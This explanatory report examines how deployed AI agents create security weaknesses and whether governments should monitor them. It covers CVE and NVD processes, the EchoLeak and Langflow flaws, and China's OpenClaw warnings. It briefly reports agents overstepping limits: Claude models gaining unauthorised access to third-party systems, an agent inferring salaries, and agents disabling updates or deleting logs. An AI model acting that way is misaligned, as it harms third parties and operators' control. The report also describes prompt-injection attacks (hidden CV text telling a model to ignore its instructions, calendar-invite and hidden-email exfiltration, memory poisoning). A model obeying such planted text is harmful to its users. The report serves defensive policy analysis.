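# Government monitoring for vulnerabilities introduced by deployed AI agents

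## What deployed AI agents are and how they create vulnerabilities

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. A deployed agent is one that customers or organisations are using, rather than one its developer is still training or testing. Agents introduce vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit or that could cause a failure without an attack, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. Government monitoring means that a public body continually finds, records, ranks and follows up these weaknesses across many organisations. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) already collect and issue warnings about flaws in ordinary software.

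Official attention to the security of AI agents is recent. In January 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 80 substantive comments, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026). On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (announced in CISA, 2026). This is the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents from these five countries, partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

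### The parts of an agent

NIST defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent further into model, harness, tools and environment. The harness is the software around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term for everything through which the model receives context, uses tools, resumes its work and produces effects outside itself. Tools are the services the model can call on, such as email or expense software, and the environment is the place where the agent runs and whatever it can reach from there. Credentials and memory also matter a good deal for security. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that get other systems to accept an agent's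 requests. Memory is what the agent stores from one session to the next.

In an example from Anthropic, an employee asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. The system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. Claude doesn't have the cap amount, so it asks to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive and continues once the employee agrees.

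Even this routine errand crosses several boundaries. The photos contain text that strangers wrote. The expense system accepts the claim because the agent presents a login, perhaps the employee's own. The shared drive probably holds much besides the expense policy, and whatever the agent reads there is added to the same text as its instructions. If the agent saves a note about the policy, that note will affect claims months later. If it visits the hotel's website for a missing invoice, it acts on a computer that belongs to neither the employee nor the employer.

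Anthropic (2026) told NIST in its comment that the same trick can work on the same model with very different results. It does little harm if the agent runs in a tightly sealed environment with few permissions, but it can do serious damage if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. A list of weak models would therefore be of little use to a monitoring body without information about how people have configured them.

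One way to sort the weaknesses is by where they are: in the agent itself, in the systems of its operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and permissions), or in someone else's systems. In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead sort risks by cause into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability) and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

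### Flaws in the agent itself

The best-known flaw is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

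In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote for security staff who took prompt injection to be the same problem as SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the form's contents separate from the commands, so the database engine never runs them. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and when it screens job applications, that text includes both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV.

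He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that an outsider can induce to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Filters for known phrases do not help much, since an attacker can always rephrase. He prefers limits outside the model and likes the rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while processing that party's text. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that in comments to NIST, two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that adapt to the defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

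Researchers have shown the attack working on widely used products. Miggo Security put an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation and sent it to a user of Google's Gemini assistant, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). The instruction took effect when the user asked about the week's meetings. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups, and gave the user a harmless reply. The security firm Radware found that white text on a white background, or text in font size 0, could carry commands into ChatGPT through a connected email account. One version planted a command in the assistant's memory so that it would persist. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent'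 zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

Memory makes detection harder. Anthropic observes that an agent may act on a false note weeks after saving it, long after filters scanned and cleared the text the note came from. Patches are also limited, because each one closes a single path but leaves the model no better able to separate instructions from data. This weakness fits poorly into public catalogues that give each software flaw its own CVE identifier.

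Unsafe settings are a more ordinary flaw, which the guidance treats as design and configuration risks. In the agencies' scenario, an agent that sorts customer support tickets checks its permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component that nobody had properly reviewed. The outdated permission lets the attacker use account functions that should require a new check every time. Because the agent isn't isolated from the other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

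### Weaknesses in the operator's systems

An agent can work as its maker intended and still leave its operator more vulnerable. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that the most pressing threat today is the widespread sharing of credentials between people and agents. An agent that logs in as an employee can access whatever the employee can, and the records will show its actions under the employee's name.

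The agencies illustrate privilege risk with an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. Other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the actions appear in the audit log as a trusted agent's routine work.

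Behaviour risks can arise without a break-in. Suppose an organisation gives an agent write access to every device so that it can install security patches, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't authorised to change the logs. Even without a malicious request, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Coding agents can also introduce vulnerabilities. Anthropic told NIST in a comment that its designers now ship code and its lawyers write evaluation scripts. The company reasonably cites this as evidence of productivity, but people who could not have written a script themselves are also badly placed to spot a security hole in it.

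The agencies use "structural risks" to mean failures that arise from the connections between agents and tools. They describe a scenario in which no single bug accounts for the whole failure. A small planning fault makes several agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system strains. Some agents produce false output, others accept it as true, and one then picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions to the rest.

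There is no agreement on who is responsible for some of these weaknesses. Researchers at XM Cyber reported that an attacker with minimal permissions in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI applications, could hijack the powerful identities the service runs under, and might then read chat sessions and the model's memories. According to The Hacker News, Google said the services were "working as intended". That leaves customers to check their own permissions, which they will do only if they know about the problem.

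### Openings in other people's systems

Agents can also find or force a way into systems whose owners have no connection to the agents. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems, and the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is another example. Several of the best-documented cases involved agents that developers were testing on the live internet, not agents released to customers. This distinction matters for deciding who is responsible for the damage, though it matters much less to the owner of the affected website.

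A flaw in one person's deployed assistant can also expose other people to attack. One form of the ChatGPT attack that Radware described spread like a worm, using the victim's inbox to pass the hidden command on to the victim's correspondents.

The owners of third-party systems are in the worst position to notice any of this. They have no contract with the operator, cannot see the agent's logs, and may not know that the visitor was an agent. The joint guidance has little for them because the agencies wrote it for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents. NIST asked how anyone could track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet. Anthropic replied that website owners should be able to tell when an agent is browsing on a user's behalf, which suggests that they often cannot.

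### Monitoring, incident reporting and audit

An operator may struggle to determine what its own agents did, a problem the agencies call accountability risk. For example, if several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong, the operator may have to trace the error through scattered, enormous and repetitive logs. The agencies recommend that operators monitor their agents closely by logging tool calls and privilege changes, setting alerts for unusual patterns, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

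Security staff also use "monitoring" to mean watching one organisation's agents. Vulnerability monitoring means looking for weaknesses shared across many deployments. Incident reporting and audit are separate activities, though people often call all of these "oversight".

| | What sets it off | What it covers | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability monitoring | No event; the work is continuous, and a newly found weakness is enough | Weaknesses across many deployments, usually without the detail of any one | Researchers, vendors and operators hold fragments; the monitoring body has what they pass on and what it finds itself |
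| Incident reporting | Harm or an unauthorised action; some schemes add near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents | One event in detail, afterwards | The operator or developer first, then whoever receives the report |
| Audit | A date, a contract or a legal duty | One organisation or system, against stated criteria | The auditor and the organisation under examination, often in confidence |

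The Gemini calendar flaw shows why the difference matters. Researchers found and disclosed it before any known attacker had used it, so there was no incident to report. An auditor examining a company that used Gemini would have had little reason to test calendar invitations for hidden commands. Only someone collecting weaknesses would have had reason to record the flaw and ask whether other assistants shared it.

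Some failures slip past all of these. Anthropic describes an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read. US federal guidance defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence "without lawful authority" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and Anthropic argues that the case meets neither part of this definition. Microsoft made a similar complaint to NIST. There is also no software bug to catalogue, and an auditor who checked the agent's permissions one at a time might find them all in order. Any monitoring body would need a definition of a weakness that includes combinations of individually harmless permissions, and Anthropic concedes that whether an action counts as a failure will often depend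 on context.

### Whether governments should do the monitoring

The case for a government role predates most deployed agents. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe that tests before release cannot fully predict what a system will do once people connect it to other tools and use it for real tasks. The missing information exists, but it is spread across different groups. The company hosting a model knows how much its customers use it and in which industries, while the company that builds an application on the model knows what users do with it. Harm tends to surface among the people affected. Sometimes one firm fills several roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In other cases the roles are split, as when Microsoft hosts a model that Mistral developed. Anyone with the hardware can also run an openly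 released model without telling its developer.

Stein and colleagues write that civil society groups do most of the work of combining monitoring information, with little access to company data, which companies have limited reason to publish. A government can compel reports, act as a neutral recipient for voluntary ones, and follow up. The evidence for this comes from analogies with other fields. US drug regulators combine doctors' observations with data on whole populations and can change a warning label or withdraw a drug. Accident investigation boards have sharply cut transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Hospital incident reporting works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. Stein and colleagues claim only that such monitoring has been at least partly effective elsewhere. They also cover AI's effects on society in general, from hiring bias to job losses,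 and security flaws are a small part of their subject.

The argument still applies fairly well to security flaws. Within a few weeks, separate security firms disclosed ways to extract private data from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and at least the ChatGPT and Gemini attacks relied on hidden text. Each vendor could see only its own product. Anthropic writes that no company can make agents secure alone, and it wants developers to share evidence and standards bodies to maintain common tests. But the same cases also support the other side, because private researchers found the flaws and OpenAI and Google fixed theirs, apparently without government involvement.

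Those who doubt the need for a government monitor say that operators hold the data and know their systems best. Whether an agent's action was resourceful or harmful depends on what the user wanted and what the organisation allows, and an outside body sees neither. In its comment to NIST, Anthropic adds that controls on individual products are hard to standardise from outside, and that rules written now could lock in designs before anyone knows which are safest. It wants government to develop measurements, shared terms and a forum for exchanging threat data. Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this position, but many other commenters share it. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new regime, and trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. However, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and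 the AI Policy Network wanted a vulnerability database for AI similar to CVE. NIST's own digest of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), lists implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards among the roles that commenters saw for government.

Stein and colleagues themselves raise further difficulties. Users expect privacy, and prompts can contain personal data. Monitoring needs funding, and industry-funded monitoring can be poor. A firm that must publish figures on misuse has a reason to look less hard for it. Details of flaws can also help attackers.

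However, operators may know less about their agents than the objection assumes. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the economics of delegation, in which the party giving orders usually knows less than the party carrying them out. He argues that conventional monitoring might not be effective when an agent makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The five countries' agencies likewise warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and that tools may act outside the area an operator watches. This is also a problem for a government monitor, which would be even further from the agents than their operators are.

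The case for government collection depends on what information is collected. An investigator judging whether one purchasing agent misbehaved needs the operator's logs, the agent's permissions and an account of what the operator asked it to do, and a ministry is unlikely to do this better than a competent operator. The case is much stronger for collecting short technical descriptions of flaws from people who would not otherwise pool them, because an analyst needs only those descriptions to notice that the same attack works on several vendors' assistants. Most of the privacy objection would no longer apply, although a central list of unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing.

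## Public vulnerability catalogues and flaws in AI agents

A public system already collects short technical descriptions of flaws in ordinary software. Vendors and security firms around the world use it, and the US government pays for much of it. China keeps its own national databases, and EU law requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Agents are software, so many of their flaws can go through the US-funded system in the usual way, but flaws in how a model behaves are much harder to record.

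### How a flaw reaches the public record

Many of the people who find flaws work for security companies, and some vendors pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for finding them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes once a fix is ready or an agreed period has run out. This gives the vendor time to repair the product before attackers learn about the problem. If the vendor doesn't respond, or if several vendors share the flaw, an outside coordinator can help. CISA does this in the United States. Poireault (2026) reported in September, in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, that the agency was moving to a new coordination platform called VINCE-NT.

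The flaw then needs an identifier that everyone can use. CVE Numbering Authorities, which include many vendors, issue these identifiers. An authority can reserve one while the flaw is still secret and publish the record later. The MITRE Corporation manages the CVE programme and CISA sponsors it, according to IT Brew's *The industry's beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026).

Most records also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage that could do. Nearly 80% of submissions already include a score when they reach the next stage, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST has run since 2005. Contractors there "enrich" each record, mainly by adding a score and a list of the affected product versions. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management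 of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains that security teams rely on these details to automate their defences and decide what to fix first. For example, a scanner can compare the list of affected versions with the software a company has installed and report any matches.

Since 2021, CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue to record which flaws have been used in attacks, information that a severity score doesn't provide. When CISA adds a flaw, federal civilian agencies have to fix it by a deadline set under a binding operational directive, which is a compulsory order to those agencies. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), such directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. Private companies don't have to meet the deadlines, although CISA urges them to.

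### The system in late 2026

The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE ran out. CISA used an option to extend it until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). In January 2026 the programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article by the trade publication CSO, reposted on longform.social (2026). CISA's acting director told CSO that the programme was fully funded. Some board members are still worried. Katie Noble of Intel described funding as a large issue at a conference this spring, and Lisa Olson of Microsoft complained that bureaucracy makes everything take "forever".

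The number of flaws is now probably the bigger problem. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The Commerce Department's inspector general expected more than 60,000 in 2026. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reported 67,000 by 18 September, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the total above 100,000 two months later. AI contributes by helping people both write code faster and find flaws in it. Madison Ficorilli, a GitHub security manager, told the conference that vulnerability reports at GitHub had risen 224% in three months and that the quality of CVEs had dropped. In September CISA published a framework for improving the CVE programme's records and governance, which it describes as a move from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era".

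NIST could not keep up even before this year's surge. Its contract for enrichment staff lapsed in February 2024 despite two years' notice, and it did not have adequate staffing again until late November. CISA also did not renew its financial support for the database that year. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*. The inspector general also found that CISA had started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, which used the same contractor as NIST and often duplicated NIST's work on the same flaws.

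On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database. It still lists them all but, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), gives priority to flaws on CISA's exploited list, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software". Critical software includes operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and security tools, but has no category for AI models or agents. A flaw in an agent-building tool may therefore have to wait for enrichment unless a federal agency runs the tool or attackers have already used the flaw. Anyone can email NIST to ask for an exception. In August, NIST asked for advice on modernising the database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four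 structural changes to the CVE system.

CISA has also become more selective. Its June directive sets each patching deadline using four criteria: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success would give the attacker partial or total control. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that deadlines range from three to 60 days and that agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the system's next major upgrade. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the three-day limit applies when a flaw meets at least three of the four criteria. Deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks.

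Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules, which tell providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows they can't. CISA checked the approach at one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws would need a fix within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the exploited list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Verizon's findings support his doubt, since organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

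The US government is also setting up Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that official promises about it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### EchoLeak and the Langflow flaws

Three flaws in widely used AI products show how the system handles agents. One was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. The other two were in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents.

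| | EchoLeak (Copilot) | Langflow, 2025 | Langflow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
| Became public | 11 June 2025 | 7 April 2025 | Mid-March 2026 |
| Severity score | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NIST) | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Added to exploited list | No known exploitation | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Deadline for federal agencies | None | 26 May 2025 | 8 April 2026 |
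| Remedy | Microsoft changes its own service | Install version 1.3.0 or later | Install the fix |

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, describes it in one sentence as "AI command injection" in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The attacker needed no login, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft is a numbering authority for its own products, so it reserved the identifier itself on 9 April 2025 and published the record nine weeks later. The record links to a write-up by security researchers at Aim Labs.

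Microsoft and NIST disagreed about how serious the flaw was. NIST scored it 7.5, which is "high", and Microsoft scored it 9.3, which is "critical". Both gave it 3.9 for ease of attack. NIST added 3.6 for impact. Microsoft added 4.7, because it judged that the attacker could also alter some data. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, in which case the CVSS formula multiplies the sum by 1.08. The disagreement is understandable, because it is hard to say where an assistant ends when its job is to read other programs' data. Readers will see fewer such disagreements because NIST no longer routinely adds a second score.

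The 2025 Langflow flaw was much more conventional. Versions before 1.3.0 ran code sent by anyone who could reach a particular web address, without requiring a login. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record, credits Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai with finding the flaw. Another security company, VulnCheck, issued the identifier. NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* shows that CISA added the flaw to the exploited list four weeks after publication and gave agencies three weeks to act. The flaw was in the software around the model, so a better model would have made no difference. An operator could find an old version with a scanner and remove the flaw by updating.

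Attackers moved faster on a second Langflow flaw in 2026. The security company Sysdig runs honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. On 18 March, within 20 hours of the flaw's disclosure, it caught attempts to exploit it, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reported that CISA listed the flaw a week later and set a deadline of 8 April. An agency that used all of that time would have been open to attack for three weeks after the first attempts. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) shows that CISA considers the attack automatable, so under the new directive agencies would probably have only three days to fix a public-facing installation. Even then, the deadline would have fallen ten days after the first attempts, because the listing took a week.

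### Flaws with no version or patch

In the EchoLeak record, the field for affected versions contains only a dash. Microsoft hosts Copilot, so every customer uses whatever version Microsoft is currently running. A scanner has no old version to look for, and customers can't delay an update or easily check what it changed. The record is still useful as a warning that data may have leaked, but it omits the dates when the exposure began and ended, which customers would need to search old logs for signs of theft. Customers also depended on Microsoft, the company responsible for the flaw, to issue the identifier. If a vendor repairs a hosted service without disclosing the flaw, outsiders may never know it existed.

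Model behaviour is even harder to describe in a catalogue. When developers fix an ordinary bug, they can usually trace it to particular lines of code, change them and repeat the test that used to fail. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) told NIST that none of this works reliably for agents. The same input can produce different results, and the cause lies among billions of model parameters. Retraining may make a failure rarer, but developers can't easily confirm that the failure has gone or that the fix also works in other situations. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also warns that generative AI can respond differently to identical inputs.

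A CVSS base score has no field for how often an attack succeeds, so an attack on an AI agent that works once in fifty attempts could get the same score as one that works every time. The low success rate may not protect anyone, because an attacker can send fifty messages. However, someone trying to confirm the flaw might test it ten times, see nothing and reject the report.

Existing categories also define some flaws by a repair that may not be possible for prompt injection. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a standard category for injection flaws, which describes a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text. In a database command, those elements might be quotation marks, which a programmer can make harmless. A prompt injection can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, so there may be no special elements to neutralise.

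As David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, nobody may ever fully remove models' vulnerability to prompt injection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, repeated this conclusion to NIST in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and cited a news report that OpenAI had expressed a similar doubt about agents that browse the web. FDD's summary is slightly misleading, though, because it refers to removing injections "once introduced into a system", whereas David C was writing about the model's underlying vulnerability to them. An operator might be able to delete a malicious instruction, but the model would still be vulnerable to others.

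Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute reached a similar conclusion after testing agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They had the agents check untrusted code for security problems, a use that vendors often advertise. Instructions hidden in the material caused the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, and the existing safeguards did not stop the attack. AI Now advises against using agents at all in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. The experiment can't show that every future design will fail, so for that claim AI Now relies on much the same argument as David C, who drew the milder conclusion that designers should limit the model's privileges.

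Prompt injection as a whole would not fit well in the exploited list. Under the Langflow entry, agencies had to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using the product. The same requirement for prompt injection could force agencies to switch off every agent that reads outside text. In practice, the catalogues can only record particular attacks on particular products, as they did with EchoLeak, so a product with no open entries isn't necessarily safe.

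Other dangers involve no flaw in the product. FDD cites an analysis by the security firm Koi, which found 824 malicious add-ons among roughly 10,700 in one marketplace for agents. Users who installed them gave the add-ons' makers access to whatever the agent could reach. The add-ons worked as their makers intended, so the makers had nothing to patch. A public list of harmful add-ons would help users, but it would be more like a list of computer viruses than like CVE.

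### Proposals for a separate system

Some organisations have therefore asked for separate arrangements for AI, such as the CVE-style database that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network want. The differences that Hayum and colleagues describe suggest that its records would need information that CVE entries usually lack: the date of the test, since the model may have changed afterwards, the tools and permissions the agent had, and the number of attempts and successes. The records would also need a way to show that a flaw has become less common but has not been fixed.

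FDD wants CISA to launch an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, which the White House had already mentioned in its AI Action Plan. Such centres let organisations in the same field exchange information about threats. FDD wants the AI centre to collect reports on how a failure spread and what it led to, as well as the technical signs of an attack. Several experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing is a key challenge.

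A restricted centre could help with flaws that cannot be completely fixed, which coordinated disclosure was never designed to handle. Finders are usually asked to delay publication because a fix is coming. When none is, a finder can stay silent indefinitely, which leaves operators unaware of the danger, or publish and help attackers. Sharing the details with a limited group of vendors and operators would be a reasonable compromise, but it would do little for small operators outside the group, and someone would have to decide who can join.

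There are good objections to a new database. Even FDD, which wants more information sharing, says the government should update its existing security frameworks. It also thinks designers should spend less effort cataloguing and patching individual flaws, and should instead start with outcomes that must never happen and build the system so that no failure can cause them. In FDD's view, most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent permission to do something it should never have been able to do. This advice is good for an organisation designing a single agent, but less helpful to an organisation deciding which permissions are dangerous, because that depends partly on what attackers have managed to do elsewhere. FDD accepts that designers using its method cannot anticipate every risk, and it also recommends monitoring.

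Duplication is a more practical objection. NIST and CISA have already paid the same contractor for overlapping work on ordinary flaws, and a third programme could easily repeat the mistake. It would also be difficult to decide which flaws belong in which system. The Langflow flaws clearly belong in CVE, but EchoLeak would qualify for both, so security teams would have to search two lists and match the entries. A database that accepted every undesirable model response could also fill up with reports that nobody can confirm, and CVE is already struggling with the quality of its submissions.

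Extending CVE looks better for most agent flaws. It already covers the software around the model, and new fields could record test conditions and success rates. Katie Noble, the board member from Intel, told IT Brew that she would love CVE to be the answer but did not want to rule out other ways of cataloguing vulnerabilities. A separate AI list would have a serious disadvantage for the US government because CISA uses CVE identifiers to decide whether a flaw counts as exploited. A flaw that appeared only on the AI list could not trigger the shorter deadlines for exploited flaws.

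## China's warnings about the OpenClaw agent in 2026

OpenClaw, an agent that controls its user's computer, spread in early 2026 among many people without security teams, which are the main users of vulnerability catalogues. Uptake was especially fast in China, where several state bodies published warnings within a few days of each other.

### An agent with one-click installation

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). It is open-source and runs on the user's own machine or a rented server. The user connects it to a language model and to services such as email, then sends it requests through a chat app. Steinberger called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot before renaming it OpenClaw at the end of January, and Chinese users call it the "lobster". Cruz quotes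 Steinberger's warning that "most non-techies should not install this" in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight.

Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, reported that the Chinese companies Tencent, Moonshot AI and Minimax had made installation much easier by offering one-click services. A high-tech zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in computing vouchers for OpenClaw projects, and Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. Local governments in Wuxi and Changshu also announced support. Some people paid strangers to install the agent. A safety notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warned that such installers might plant malware or steal keys.

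Many of the security problems began with the control panel, a web page from which the user runs the agent. Cruz explains that the set-up program lets the user choose whether the panel accepts connections only from the same machine, from any network the machine is on, or through a private network. Someone who rents a server and wants to reach the agent from a phone has good reason to choose the second option, which can put the panel on the public internet. OpenClaw blocks insecure remote connections by default, but the user can switch that check off. It then requires a password or token, but accepts one as short as the single letter "a". Some users instead install a reverse proxy, a program that passes outside requests to OpenClaw on the same machine. These requests then appear to be local, which may leave the panel open to anyone.

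OpenClaw's plug-ins, called skills, were another problem. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) described more than 230 malicious skills that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February on the code-sharing site GitHub and on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official plug-in registry. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading systems and similar tools, and their instructions tricked users into downloading malware.

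OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws. One let a malicious website take over a developer's agent without the developer doing anything, according to WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre. The version of 29 January fixed it.

### The Chinese notices

China's industry ministry warned about OpenClaw on 5 February, while its use was still growing rapidly worldwide. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks* reported that the ministry had found people running the agent with inadequate security settings.

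The best-known alert came on 10 March from CNCERT, the national CERT. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) places CNCERT under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The news site Huanqiu reprinted the alert in full as *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026). CNCERT cited several published flaws of medium or high severity and plug-ins already known to be malicious. It also warned that prompt injection through a web page could leak the user's keys, and that the agent could misunderstand a request and delete emails or important production data. CNCERT wrote that improper installation and use had already created serious risks, but it described no specific case and did not say how many installations were affected. It advised keeping the control panel off the internet, isolating the agent, keeping logs, installing patches promptly and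 using only signed plug-ins from trusted sources.

The next day the industry ministry's vulnerability database, NVDB (unrelated to NIST's similarly named database), issued "six dos and six don'ts", as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reported. NVDB drafted the list with agent providers, security companies and operators of platforms that collect vulnerability reports, according to the text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026).

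NVDB covered office work, software development, personal assistance and financial trading separately. In trading, for example, an attacker could plant a false entry in the agent's memory and cause bad trades, or a malfunctioning agent could place order after order. NVDB therefore recommended human review and an emergency cut-off. Some of its advice was simple enough for a beginner, such as avoiding any plug-in that asks for a password or tells the user to download a ZIP file. It also told users to check regularly whether their agent was visible from the internet and to take it offline if it was.

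On 12 March a state research centre for industrial information security issued a notice about the use of OpenClaw in factories. The notice, in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), reported more than 80 known flaws. The centre warned that an agent on an operator's workstation could ignore a valid instruction and issue a wrong one, which might stop a production line or damage equipment, but it cited no factory where this had happened. It told companies to keep OpenClaw off industrial control networks and referred them to existing industrial security rules and to NVDB's list.

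On 13 March, the public security ministry's information centre published the most detailed figures, which appear in Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026). Its monitoring had found more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. The centre counted 258 flaws disclosed over the software's history. Of 82 recent ones, it rated 12 critical and 21 high.

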